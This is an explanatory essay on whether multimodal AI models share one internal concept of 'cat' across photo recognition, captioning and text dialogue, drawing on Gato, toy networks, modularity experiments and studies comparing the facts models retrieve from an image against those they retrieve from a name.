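# Whether a model that can describe a cat and recognise one in a photo has a shared internal concept of cat

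## What would it mean for a model to have one concept of cat?

A multimodal model is a neural network that works with more than one kind of data, most often images and text. Many can name the animal in a photo, caption the photo and answer typed questions about the animal. A model that can do all of this for cats might use a single internal concept of cat throughout, several unconnected ones, or something in between. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, have tools for telling these possibilities apart, but they need to make the question more precise before they can use those tools to answer it.

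A well-known early example is Gato, which the AI laboratory DeepMind presented in May 2022. Gato was a single network with about 1.2 billion weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. DeepMind trained it on 604 tasks. Most were control tasks, such as playing video games or moving a robot arm, and a handful involved language and everyday pictures. DeepMind's paper *A Generalist Agent* (2022) reports that the network used the same weights for every task, and that the context determined whether it output text, button presses or joint torques. The paper's first figure of Gato at work includes a photo that Gato captioned "A cat that is sitting next to a brick wall", and a conversation in which it correctly names Paris as the capital of France but fails to produce a poem. The figure shows that the same weights could caption a cat and hold a conversation, but it doesn't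 show whether Gato had one internal concept of cat or two.

Gato could process both pictures and words because DeepMind converted everything into one long sequence. A tokeniser splits text into pieces of words and gives each piece a number from a vocabulary of 32,000. During training, Gato learned a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each entry in that vocabulary. The procedure cuts a picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, ordered row by row from the top left, and a small image network turns each square into a vector of the same length as those for word pieces. A picture 224 pixels wide and high would give 14 × 14 = 196 vectors. The main network, a transformer (the design behind today's chatbots), then receives a sequence of equal-length vectors, some from text and some from pixels.

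The vector for an image patch showing a cat and the vector for the word "cat" have the same length, but that doesn't make them similar, any more than a shared alphabet makes Finnish similar to Italian. If they become similar at all, it happens deeper in the model, as a result of training.

In training, Gato had to predict the next item in the sequence from the items before it. DeepMind masked part of the sequence so that only text and actions counted as targets. In symbols, training lowered

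loss = − Σ mᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the item at position i, p is the probability that Gato assigned to it given everything earlier, and mᵢ is 1 for text and actions and 0 for image patches. Gato therefore never had to predict what a cat looks like. In the captioning data, a cat photo affected the weights only through the words that came after it. That gave training a reason to turn the photo into something useful for predicting words like "cat" and "wall". It left open whether this something has any connection with what Gato computes when it reads the word "cat" in a sentence.

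The everyday pictures in Gato's training data came with captions, surrounding web page text, or questions and answers. DeepMind did not include a plain recognition set, in which each photo has only a single label such as "cat". Gato could in principle answer "What animal is this?", since it had trained on questions about pictures. But it is an example of captioning and dialogue in one network, with recognition present only in the form of a question.

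Gato is now an old model. Its context window, the amount of input it could use at one time, was 1,024 tokens. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a trade roundup that relies on the vendors' own pages, lists 1,000,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Fable 5.2 takes text and images and outputs text. Google Cloud's product page *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT* describes one of Google's smaller open models, released in April 2026, which takes text, documents and images and outputs only text. Other models can also produce images or video. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a model that takes text, images, audio and video and produces video, and *Argus-Unified* (2026) presents a compact model that can output either text or an image.

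This 2022 novelty is thus now an ordinary product feature, and a far more capable one. The question of whether a model has a shared internal concept of cat remains, and outsiders cannot easily study it in the newest commercial models. Every model in TecAdmin's roundup is closed, so customers can send inputs and receive outputs but cannot download the weights. Anyone who wants to examine a model's internals has to use an open model such as Gemma or work for the company that makes the closed one.

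### From a photo to a sentence

Each layer of a network takes in numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes the results to the next layer. The numbers computed at a given layer and position for a given input are called activations. They change with every photo and sentence, while the weights stay fixed after training. A claim that a model "has a concept of cat" is mostly a claim that some pattern in its activations appears when the input involves cats and affects what the network does next.

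Most of the models that matter for this question are vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. *Generalist Multimodal AI* (Munikoti, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a review of such designs, divides the usual route from input to output into stages. First, the model splits a photo into small pieces. A vision encoder then turns the pieces into a list of vectors. A small trained part, which the review calls projection and many engineers call an adapter, converts these vectors into ones that the language model can take in. This part can be as simple as a single layer of multiplication and addition. The language model then does most of the processing, and a last stage turns its activations into output.

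Munikoti and colleagues give two reasons why engineers put a language model in the middle. Language models already hold a lot of knowledge from training on enormous amounts of text, and people mostly want to type to these systems and read the replies. In this arrangement, the language model often had its own way of handling the word "cat" before engineers connected it to a vision encoder, which was usually trained separately and had its own way of handling cat photos. Munikoti and colleagues warn that separately trained encoders can produce representations that don't match, so the adapter has to bridge the difference. It could translate cat photos into the language model's existing representation of cats, or it could produce a new representation that the language model learns to caption through a separate process.

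*Argus-Unified* describes how a vision encoder passes an image to a language model. The encoder turns the image into a row of tokens, which is placed among the conversation's text tokens with a marker at each end. One language model then processes the whole sequence. The system uses continuous vectors to interpret images and discrete tokens, which are closer to dictionary entries, to produce them. So even within one modality (a form in which information arrives, such as image or text), a model can encode a cat in more than one way. Not every model has a separate vision encoder. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) describes a Google model from June 2026 as "encoder-free".

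A representation, in the stricter sense used here, is an activation pattern that carries information about something and is available to later computation. The second condition is harder to meet than the first. The pixels of a photo determine whether it shows a cat, and so do the activations of an early layer that has discarded little information, but that information is scattered over thousands of numbers in a form that no single later step could use. Before a network can name the animal, some layer must put "cat" in a form that the following layers can use.

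A shared concept, then, is a representation that both photos of a thing and words for it produce, and that the model uses in several tasks. This requires much less than people usually mean by having a concept, since the model needn't understand cats in any deep sense, let alone have experience of them. But the representation must be of the animal and not only the word. Suppose a pattern appears for the typed word "cat" and for a photo of a sign with "CAT" painted on it, but not for a photo of an actual cat or for the phrase "the pet that purrs and chases mice". That pattern represents the three letters of the word, even though it occurs with both text and images.

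### Three tasks, two questions

A task here is a kind of input paired with a kind of output. (DeepMind counted more finely, treating each game and each dataset as a separate task, for a total of 604.) Three tasks matter for the question about cats.

| Task | Input | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Photo | Label | A photo of a cat gives "cat" |
| Captioning | Photo | Sentence | The same photo gives "A cat is asleep on a sofa" |
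| Dialogue | Text | Text | "Why do cats purr?" gives an answer in sentences |

Recognition and captioning start from the same photo, and captioning and dialogue both produce sentences. Recognition and dialogue have the least in common, since recognition turns pixels into a single label and text-only dialogue involves no pixels. A chat about an uploaded photo combines dialogue with image input, so it is a poor test of a shared concept. If the model discusses the cat sensibly, everything it says may have come from the photo.

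The label in the first row can come about in quite different ways. An old-fashioned image classifier has a fixed list of classes and outputs a score for each. Its "cat" is a position in the list, and the network may never have processed the word. A dual encoder works by comparison. Csákány (2026), in *Clipstral*, presents a recent one with 1.2 billion parameters, by coincidence about the size of Gato, in which one part turns images into vectors and another part turns text into vectors in the same space. To label a photo, such a system computes the photo's vector v and a vector tₖ for each candidate text ("a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog" and so on), and picks the text for which the two are most similar, commonly the one with the largest cosine

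cos(v, tₖ) = (v · tₖ) / (|v| |tₖ|).

A contrastive model such as CLIP needs no special training on the list of labels, but it can't hold a conversation or write a caption from scratch. A generative vision-language model produces "cat" as text, through the same output layer it uses for everything else. Its label is more or less a one-word caption, so recognition and captioning have a lot in common from the start.

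Any test for a concept has to account for the limits of recognition, however the label comes about. Csákány also introduces a benchmark of small details in high-resolution images. Every encoder tested scored within 10 points of chance when given the full images. If a model fails to connect a tiny cat in the corner of a photo with the word "cat", it probably never picked up the cat, so the failure is weak evidence of how it organises what it does pick up.

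The table suggests two questions. Do the photo and the word lead to a shared internal state? And does the network produce the label, the caption and the answer all from that state? Most of the evidence bears on one question or the other.

A model could share a representation of cat across some tasks but not others. It might turn every cat photo into one internal state and use that state for both labelling and captioning, while the typed word "cat" leads to a different state used only in dialogue. That model would have separate visual and verbal concepts of cat. Another model might map photos and the word to a common state but not use it for captioning, relying instead on features such as fur, ears and sofas that often occur with the word "cat" in captions. Finding that recognition and captioning share a representation of cat doesn't show whether conversation uses it too, because the finding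 would also be true of the first model. People easily miss this because captioning and chatting both produce fluent English.

It also matters where in the network one looks. At the very start a photo and a word have to differ, since one arrives as pixels and the other as an entry in a vocabulary. At the very end, in a model that outputs text, they have to agree to some extent. The last layer gives each candidate word a score, and in a standard transformer the score for "cat" is

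score(cat) = u · h

where h is the vector of activations at the last layer and u is a fixed vector that belongs to the word "cat". Whenever "cat" is the likely next word, in any task, h must point far enough towards u for "cat" to beat the alternatives. So some resemblance between tasks just before the output comes for free, and nobody should count it as a discovery. What one would like to know is whether the routes from photo and word have already met in the middle layers, where nothing in the design forces them to.

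### Five things that "shared" can mean

Writers on multimodal models use "shared" loosely, to mean different things. Google DeepMind stressed that Gato has the same weights for all its tasks. Csákány writes of a shared space for images, videos and text, and Munikoti and colleagues of a "shared semantic space" in which the central language model reasons. A reader could accept any of these descriptions and still not know whether the model has one concept of cat. There are at least five claims someone might have in mind, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

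1. The same weights handle both tasks. The design of the model shows this: there is one network, with no separate copy for each task.
2. "Cat" can be read out in both cases. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations, would show this if one probe succeeded on photos and another on text.
3. The geometry is similar. Measurements of distance would show this, if cat lay close to dog and far from car among the activations for photos and did the same among the activations for words.
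4. The same units or directions respond. A unit is one of the numbers in a layer, and a direction is a fixed weighted combination of them. To show this, a researcher would have to find one that goes up for cats in photos and for cats in text, and for little else.
5. Both tasks causally use one state. An intervention would show this: alter the state, and the caption and the answer both change to match.

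Sharing weights is a weak test of whether a model has one concept of cat, because a single network can have room for many separate things. An engineer could put a captioning network and a chatbot side by side, set every connection between them to zero, and call the result one model with one set of weights. Training is unlikely to produce such a clean separation, but Gato passes the test just because it was built with one set of weights, which is very little evidence that it has a shared concept of cat. Stronger evidence has to come from its behaviour and activations, which DeepMind began to examine with some transfer experiments and a plot of Gato's internal vectors.

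A model can encode "cat" in different directions for photos and words, even when probes can read it out from both and the geometry is identical. In a toy layer with only two numbers, photos of a cat, a dog and a car might produce the activations (5, 0), (4, 1) and (0, 0), while the words "cat", "dog" and "car" produce (0, 5), (−1, 4) and (0, 0). One probe can pick out the cat photo perfectly by checking whether the first number is above 4.5, and another can pick out the word "cat" by applying the same test to the second number. The distances also match, with cat and dog √2 apart and cat and car 5 apart in both sets. But the words' arrangement is the photos' arrangement rotated by ninety degrees. The first number, which identifies a cat in a photo, is 0 for the word "cat", so a later layer that relied on it would miss the word.

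Now suppose that training had turned the words back, so that "cat" also gave (5, 0). The same direction would respond to both the word and the photo, but the model might still use it only for captioning. The layers that produce conversation might get their information about cats from another part of the network instead of these two numbers. In that case, shifting the activations from (5, 0) to dog's (4, 1) would change the cat in the caption to a dog but leave the answer to "Why do cats purr?" unchanged. A causal test is therefore stronger evidence than any amount of correlation, and it is the only item on the list that directly checks whether the outputs come from the common state.

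The stronger claims on this list do not always include the weaker ones. Clipstral processes images and text in separate towers, so a cat photo and the word "cat" go through different weights, and the system fails the weakest test. It still places photos and matching texts close enough together, relative to the alternatives, that comparing them yields good labels. The two strongest claims can also hold without much similarity in the overall geometry. A network could have a single state for cats that every task uses, while arranging furniture or vehicles quite differently for photos and for words.

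Sharing can also be partial, which seems more likely in real networks than either extreme. A model stores many things about cats, including how they look, what they eat and how the word "cat" behaves in a sentence. Coat colour is useful for captioning a photo but not for answering a question about purring. The two tasks could use the same internal state to represent that the subject is a cat, and separate states for the details. So a proper answer has to specify what the tasks share, at which layers, and how much of the output depends on it.

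## Why does being able to do both tasks not settle it?

A model's ability to caption cat photos and answer questions about cats doesn't show whether it has one concept of cat or two. Someone might infer one shared concept because a single network does both tasks, or two separate concepts because pictures and conversation are so different. Both inferences are claims about the model's activations, but they are based only on how people describe the model from outside, without examining those activations.

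### One network, so one concept?

In May 2022, soon after Gato came out, a sceptical machine-learning researcher challenged the first conclusion in an online discussion, asking how Gato differed from a storage bucket of separate models plus a small script that picks which one to run. If there were no difference, the prompt would just select a model, as a file name does, and Gato would be a larger version of the unconnected captioning network and chatbot described earlier.

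The sceptic was thinking mostly of games and robots. For those tasks, Google DeepMind first trained specialist agents and then trained Gato to imitate recordings of them, so separate models did exist beforehand. Others in the discussion pointed out that the captions and conversations came from people and web pages, so there was no specialist cat captioner to copy. The objection still applies, because training could have built separate machinery for each task inside one set of weights, whatever the source of the data.

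Gato could in principle have held a separate player for every game. Divided evenly, its weights come to about 2 million per task, which would be too few for a chatbot. But in *Gato's Generalisation* (2022), a deliberately one-sided critique, Oliver Sourbut points out that earlier game-playing networks learned single Atari games with roughly one million.

Sourbut guessed that Gato uses the format of its input to detect the kind of task, tags the input with it, and processes different kinds along mostly separate routes. He labelled this as speculation and proposed ways to check it, such as training a probe to read the task from each layer. A successful probe would not prove much, because even a model with a single concept of cat has to keep track of whether it is writing a caption or holding a conversation, so the task should be readable from its activations anyway. Sourbut's theory also requires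 the information about cats to take a different form depending on the tag.

Google DeepMind took 100 samples from each of 11 tasks, recorded Gato's activations halfway through the network, averaged them over 128 tokens and plotted the results in two dimensions. Samples from the same task clustered together, as one would expect if Gato kept its skills separate. But a large part of the cluster for web pages with pictures overlapped the cluster for plain text. Neither result is strong evidence about whether Gato has a shared concept of cat. Web pages with pictures also contain a lot of text, so some overlap was likely even without shared concepts, and averaging over 128 tokens obscures what Gato computed for any single image patch or word.

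The team also tested whether training on pictures and text helped a smaller version of Gato learn four new control tasks. The training helped with collecting apples in a simulated 3D world, made no difference to swinging up a pole, and hurt performance on a robotic assembly task. On Atari boxing, a network that started from random weights seemed to do better than any that had first trained on other data. If Gato were purely a bucket of separate skills, the training would not have helped with the apples. But both DeepMind and Sourbut suspect that it helped because Gato reused what it had learned about processing images, which falls far short of having a shared concept of anything in those images.

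### Different tasks, so different concepts?

People decide where one task stops and the next begins, so the opposite conclusion is wrong to treat tasks as parts of the network. *Towards General Purpose Vision Systems* (Gupta, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) presents GPV-1, a system that takes an image and a written instruction and returns text, boxes around objects, or both. The paper explicitly defines a task as a predefined combination of skills and concepts, where skills are operations, such as classification or captioning, and concepts are nouns, such as "car" or "dog". For example, the classification task of ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photos, applies one skill to 1,000 concepts.

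By this definition, ImageNet is one task only because its makers bundled the 1,000 nouns together. Someone else could call it 1,000 tasks, or two (cats and everything else), without changing the weights of a network trained on it. The word "concept" here means only an entry in a dataset, so a system can perform a skill on the concept "cat" whatever its internals look like.

In many earlier systems the boundary between tasks did at least correspond to something in the machinery. A system that classified ImageNet photos and located objects in another dataset would typically have one output part with 1,000 classes and a second with 80. GPV-1 has no such division. "What kind of object is this?" and "What is going on in the image?" pass through the same encoders and come out through the same text decoder, and only the wording of the instruction tells them apart. Between the two lies a question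 like "What animal is this and what is it doing?", which is half recognition and half captioning. Anyone who thinks that recognition and captioning must use different concepts of cat would have to say at which wording the concept changes. (Gupta and colleagues went on to test whether GPV-1 carries knowledge of an object from one skill to another, and report that it reuses some.)

Google DeepMind didn't give Gato a number identifying the task either. Instead, a quarter of the training sequences began with an extract from another run of the same task, and after training the team used a suitable prompt to get a caption or a chat. Gato may still have learned to detect the task and use a separate representation of cats in each, as Sourbut's guess would suggest. If so, the separation arose during training rather than by design, and it can't be inferred from DeepMind's list of tasks.

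### Networks small enough to check by hand

A hypothetical network receives either a photo of a cat or the word "cat" and must answer one of two questions: what is the animal called, or what sound does it make? The inputs are p = 1 and w = 0 for the photo, and p = 0 and w = 1 for the word. The network scores each possible answer to the question and outputs the one with the highest score.

Network A sends both inputs to one hidden unit, which feeds every answer:

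h = p + w

score(cat) = h, score(meow) = h, score(purr) = 0 × h

Network B has one hidden unit for each input, and each unit has its own wires to the answers:

h₁ = p, h₂ = w

score(cat) = h₁ + h₂, score(meow) = h₁ + h₂, score(purr) = 0 × h₁ + 0 × h₂

(To make these units carry information about cats in particular, picture the same wiring repeated for dogs, cows and so on, with each animal's units at 0 whenever the input is a different animal.)

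The input can be a photo or a word, and the task can be to give the name or the sound, which makes four cases. In A, h is 1 for both inputs, so "cat" and "meow" score 1 and "purr" scores 0. In B, one hidden unit is 1 and the other is 0, which gives the same sums. Since the scores match in all four cases, repeating the tasks can't reveal which network is being tested.

Suppose we now retrain both networks through text only, presenting the word, asking for the sound, and counting "purr" as correct instead of "meow". For simplicity, training adjusts only the wires from the hidden units to the answers. Ordinary training changes such a wire in proportion to the activation of the unit it starts from, so a wire from a unit at 0 doesn't change. In A, the wire to "meow" weakens and the wire to "purr" strengthens until "purr" wins. The photo activates the same unit, which uses the same wires, so A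 now answers "purr" to the photo as well, although the retraining included no photos. In B, the photo's unit stayed at 0 throughout, so its wires never changed. B answers "purr" to the word but still answers "meow" to the photo.

We can also tell the networks apart by cutting a hidden unit, which means fixing its activation at 0. A has only one hidden unit, and without it A can't answer any of the four questions. Without its photo unit, B can't name the animal in the photo or give the animal's sound, but it still answers both questions about the word.

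Retraining and cutting are small versions of the transfer test and the intervention test, and they measure slightly different things. A third network, C, shows the difference. It also has two hidden units, but each handles a different question, one names and the other sounds, and both units take input from the photo and the word.

| | A: one unit for everything | B: one unit per input | C: one unit per question |
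|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | "cat" and "meow" for photo and word | The same | The same |
| Sound for the photo after text-only retraining | "purr" | "meow" | "purr" |
| Effect of cutting one unit | Loses everything | Loses the photo or the word | Loses names or sounds |

A and C do equally well on the transfer test because in both, the photo and the word lead to a shared state before the model produces the sound. Only the cut shows that C produces its names and its sounds from separate states. B lacks sharing between its inputs, while C lacks it between its outputs.

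Results from real networks are rarely this clean. If retraining could also add a new wire straight from the word to "purr", network A might learn the new sound for the word and keep "meow" for the photo, so an absence of transfer is weaker evidence than its presence. Cutting is also harder, because the units of a real network aren't labelled, and most of the work is finding the circuit (the small set of components that suffices for a task). Still, the basic point holds for networks of any size. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), a theoretical preprint, states that two representations can be equivalent in all observations and still differ under intervention.

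### What training tends to build

The wiring of the toy networks was chosen in advance, whereas a real network gets its wiring from training. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested which kind of wiring training produces when reuse ought to be easy. Each small network received four two-digit numbers and had to add the first to the second and the third to the fourth, keeping only the last two digits of each result. Each pair had its own input and output units, but the operation was the same, so one adder could be used for both.

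The researchers froze the trained weights and then learned an on/off switch for each one, with a penalty that turned off every weight the chosen sum didn't need. With only the weights for the first pair switched on, the networks added the first pair perfectly but got the second right 1% of the time, no better than guessing. When the researchers instead removed only the weights that the first pair needed, a plain feedforward network, which passes information once from input to output, still added the second pair correctly 94% of the time on average. An LSTM, which works in steps and keeps a memory between them, managed 100%. So training had built two nearly independent adders, much as in network B.

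In a companion experiment, the networks used the same input and output units for addition and multiplication. The two operations shared more weights near the input and output than in between. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depended more on where information enters and leaves the network than on how similar the computations are. If that carried over to cats, recognition and captioning would share many weights simply because both start from the photo. Processing the photo and processing the word "cat" would share fewer, even though both refer to the same animal.

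The networks could have shared more than they did. In another test, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits repeatedly, with the pixels scrambled differently each time. It could have learned a new first layer to undo each scrambling and kept the later layers. Instead, it mostly used new weights while unused ones were available, and began to share only when they ran out. When the researchers biased the starting conditions towards weights already in use, the later layers did share significantly. Their explanation is that reuse requires information from different sources to arrive in the same form. In a standard network, the same weights have to both carry the information and transform it, and training rarely finds a combination that does both. The difficulty with a photo and a word is getting them into the same form.

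These networks were small, and the method measures shared weights, whereas a shared concept depends on activations. In network A, the photo and the word reach the hidden unit through different weights but produce the same state. A model can therefore have a shared concept even if it reuses few weights near the input. Low reuse is stronger evidence against a shared concept in the double sum, where sharing was also low in the middle of the network.

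Networks A and B agree on four cases, while the two networks compared in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) agree on practically every possible input. Each of the paper's networks takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the finished picture shows everything the network can do. The first network draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked as parents for the next round. For the second, the researchers took a network with the same layout but random weights and trained it conventionally to reproduce that skull. The two skulls look identical.

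Each hidden unit in such a network also has a value at every pixel, so the researchers could draw it as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate units correspond to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained copy, the two halves match only at the final output, after 12 layers of irregular patches. Changing certain individual weights in the bred network changes the height of the mouth or makes the skull wink, while changing weights in the copy smears the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's internal structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores what should be one thing in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent interfere with each other.

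Kumar and colleagues checked whether the copy only looks disordered from the wrong angle, like the rotated toy layer described earlier. They redrew the activations along their main directions of variation and changed the weights in random directions, and the contrast remained.

Kumar and colleagues have much weaker evidence about large models. In all three trials, GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They take this as clear evidence that GPT-3 used different methods to count the two sets of items. But a single shared method would give the same wrong total if GPT-3 had garbled one of the numbers before adding. The later GPT-4 gets both sums right, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show whether separate methods had merged or had each become more reliable.

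*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) shows that a change in training can make the inside of a network more orderly while barely changing its output. The researchers, two of whom also worked on the skull paper, trained one network to draw a butterfly while keeping its activations easy for a second network to compress. The first network drew nearly the same butterfly with or without this addition, but with it the hidden units followed the butterfly's symmetry much more closely.

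The same team trained small transformers on division problems in modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders. Without the addition, a transformer reached 99% on its training problems in under 1,000 steps, but stayed near 0% on unseen problems for tens of thousands of steps. It took about 79,000 steps to reach 99% on those. The best version of the new method cut the typical wait by a factor of about 12. For most of the original wait, only the unseen problems revealed that anything was missing, because the training score was already nearly perfect. So behaviour can tell us about internals if the questions are new enough, although the case of the two skulls suggests that even complete agreement would not settle the question.

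### Reasons to expect one concept anyway

*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) gives the classic argument for sharing. When a network's outputs all draw on the same hidden layer, training it on several tasks at once adjusts each hidden unit according to the sum of the error signals from all the outputs. If two tasks benefit from the same feature, both signals push a unit towards it, and random mistakes in the training answers partly cancel out. The network can also learn a feature that it would hardly have learned from one task alone, because the feature is easy to learn from another task. Caruana calls this eavesdropping. Labelling and captioning both benefit from detecting a cat, so one would expect training on both to improve a single cat detector.

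Caruana's experiments supported the argument. In one, a network had to find the doorknob and tell single doors from double doors in images from a robot's camera. Training it to locate door edges, frames and other features at the same time cut the error by 24% on the first task and 31% on the second, compared with the best network trained on that task alone. To find out why, Caruana shuffled the training answers for the extra tasks among the images. The benefit disappeared, so it had come from the information in those answers and not from a side effect of having more outputs.

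He also looked directly at which hidden units the tasks used. He trained one network with 64 hidden units on 120 small functions of the form "if A is more than a half, give B, otherwise give C", with the letters drawn from a set of six. Although the training didn't indicate which functions were related, functions with more letters in common relied more on the same hidden units, and those with none in common tended slightly to use different ones.

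This is compatible with the double sum, where training built two adders for one job, because the inputs differ. All of Caruana's tasks receive the same inputs, so two outputs can use the same hidden unit without the network having to route separate inputs to it. In the double sum, the two pairs of numbers came in through different units, as a photo and a word do. Caruana's argument therefore gives good reason to expect recognition and captioning to share a representation of cats, but much weaker reason to expect text-only dialogue to share it.

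Joint training can even make two tasks less likely to share a solution. In one of Caruana's constructed examples, two tasks had one good solution in common, and each had another of its own. Training on the first task strongly favoured its own solution. Training on the second task alone favoured neither of its solutions, but training on both together usually led the second to its own solution, because the first task pulled the hidden layer away from the shared one.

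Limited capacity is another reason to expect sharing. A network without room for a separate concept of cat for each task has to share, and in the scrambled-digits experiment a network did so once it had filled up. (Caruana's gains didn't depend on a shortage, since his joint networks did better even when they were larger than all the single-task networks combined.) It is hard to say whether a large model is short of room, because it has billions of weights but also an enormous amount to store. Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen if a network had to draw trillions of skulls instead of one. It might merge the two halves into one symmetric design, or it might accumulate more patchwork with a smaller error. They leave the experiment to others, but expect fracture to persist longest where examples are scarce. Cats are abundant in both photos and text, so they are among the things a model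 is most likely to have unified, and a shared concept of cat wouldn't guarantee a shared concept of a rarer animal such as the okapi.

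## Does the model know the same things about a cat it sees and a cat it reads about?

A model with one concept of cat should be able to use the same facts about cats whether a question names the animal or shows it. Researchers test this by writing each question in two versions, one with a name ("How long is a cat pregnant?") and one with a photo ("How long is the animal in this photo pregnant?"), and comparing the model's answers to each pair. The photo mustn't show the answer, which rules out questions about eye colour, for example. Both versions call for the same kind of output, so the comparison tests whether the photo and the word lead to the same knowledge.

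Suppose a model answers one such question about each of 100 animals, and gets 80 right from the name but only 60 from the photo. The gap could have three explanations:

1. The model didn't recognise some of the animals. It may have plenty of facts about the okapi but take the okapi in the photo for a zebra.
2. It recognised the animal too late. In language models, the early layers do much of the work of looking up facts about whatever the text names. If the model identifies the okapi only in its middle layers, those early layers have already finished.
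3. It has separate knowledge for each route, so that some of the facts it learned from text are available only through the word.

Only separate knowledge for photos and text would count against a shared concept. If the model recognised the cat too late in its processing, it would still have one store of facts, but would have trouble using it for photos. If the model failed to recognise the cat at all, for example because it was tiny and in the corner of the photo, that would be weak evidence either way.

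Researchers can rule out failed recognition by asking the model to name what each photo shows, then comparing its answers from photos and from names only for the items it named correctly. Suppose the model correctly names 70 of the 100 animals, and all 60 of its correct answers from photos are about those 70. If it also gets 60 of the 70 right from the name, failed recognition explains the whole gap. If it gets 68 right from the name, the remaining gap of 8 needs another explanation.

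### Facts that go missing

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, applied this filter to celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an early open vision-language model, correctly named 925 of the subjects. On questions about those subjects, it averaged 45.3% accuracy when given the name and 27.6% when given the photo. When asked for the spouse or parent of the person in a photo, it commonly gave that person's own name instead, having identified the person but not retrieved the fact about them.

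A photo can also help in ways that have nothing to do with stored knowledge. Cohen and colleagues mention an athlete whose French national team uniform gives away their language. Clues like this would make the gap look smaller than it is.

In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) used more ordinary things, including insects, vehicles, foods and handwritten digits. They kept a question only if the model could name the object in the photo and could answer correctly when given both the photo and the name. They also dropped questions the model could answer from a meaningless image without the name, since it could have guessed those answers. Across seven models from 2023, average accuracy was 84.70% from the name and 42.05% from the photo. The gap was widest for sums with a handwritten digit, such as adding 17 to a 5. Although the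 models could recognise the digit, their accuracy fell from 98.66% when they were given its name to 31.28% when they had only the photo.

This filter is stricter than the one Cohen and colleagues used, but it favours the name. It kept only questions the model had answered correctly when given both the name and the photo, and it didn't require a correct answer from the photo without the name. That tends to raise the score from the name, so part of the gap may come from the filter.

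The gap is much smaller in some later models. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, tested 14 models on 1,000 questions each, again discarding anything the model failed to identify. Eleven did worse from photos than from text. The table gives selected results from all three studies.

| Study | Model | Correct from name | Correct from photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.3% | 27.6% |
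| Cohen and colleagues | LLaVA-1.6-34B | 65.6% | 53.4% |
| Cohen and colleagues | Qwen2-VL | 47.6% | 43.3% |
| Ashok and colleagues | Average of seven models | 84.70% | 42.05% |
| Venhoff and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% |
| Venhoff and colleagues | GPT-4o | 77% | 73% |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49% | 53% |

The studies used different questions, so only the two scores within a row are comparable. In the LLaVA and Qwen rows from Venhoff and colleagues, the score from the name belongs to the text-only language model, before vision was added. Adding vision involves training that changes the language model's weights, so part of the difference between the two scores may come from facts the model lost or gained in that training.

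A cat is a kind of animal, not an individual like a celebrity or a glacier. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, come closer to the question about cats, because half of their work uses photos of animal and plant species. They asked four open models questions such as where a moth is native to. If a model recognised the species but answered wrongly, they asked again with the name in the question and the photo still there. In 13.0 to 21.3% of cases, depending on the model, it then corrected its answer. No model answered more than 20.8% correctly from the photo alone. So of the facts that each model could produce in at least one of these two ways, it produced more than a third only after the question named the species.

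That share is probably too high. The researchers reworded the question after every wrong answer but never after a right one, and some answers would change under any rewording. The recognition check was also easy. The researchers asked "Is the plant in the image [plant name]?" and counted the species as recognised if the model answered yes to the true name and no to three others. A model can pass by matching a photo to a name it is given, without being able to produce the name itself. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pass while representing the species too coarsely to answer the question about it, and they don't treat their categories as causes.

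In more than half of the questions about species, the model recognised the species but got the answer wrong with or without the name. We can't use these cases to judge whether the model shares knowledge between images and text, because it showed no sign of knowing the fact from either.

### Too late, or stored separately?

Venhoff and colleagues favour late recognition as the explanation. They trained probes to identify the object in a photo from each layer of five models. In the three LLaVA models, which had large gaps, the probes did poorly until the middle or late layers. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had little or no gap, the probes did well from the earliest layers. Late recognition would produce this pattern, but the study covered only five models, and Gemma and Qwen also had far more training on images.

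Cohen and colleagues proposed the same explanation and then found a result that doesn't fit its simplest version. In two LLaVA variants, they separated the subjects that the model could identify from a very early stage of processing from those that needed more layers. Early identification should have left more time to look up the fact. Yet the gap between name and photo was 18.2 and 18.3 points for the early group, and 15.4 and 17.0 points for the late one. Their suggestion is that the identity was present where the model processes the photo, but didn't reach the words of the question soon enough. The two studies are compatible on this reading, since Venhoff and colleagues trained their probes on activations at the words of the question. The delay would then lie in passing the identity on. (A more direct test is back-patching, which copies a late layer's result into an earlier layer to give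 the lookup a second chance, and which *Hopping Too Late* (2024) introduced for text-only models.)

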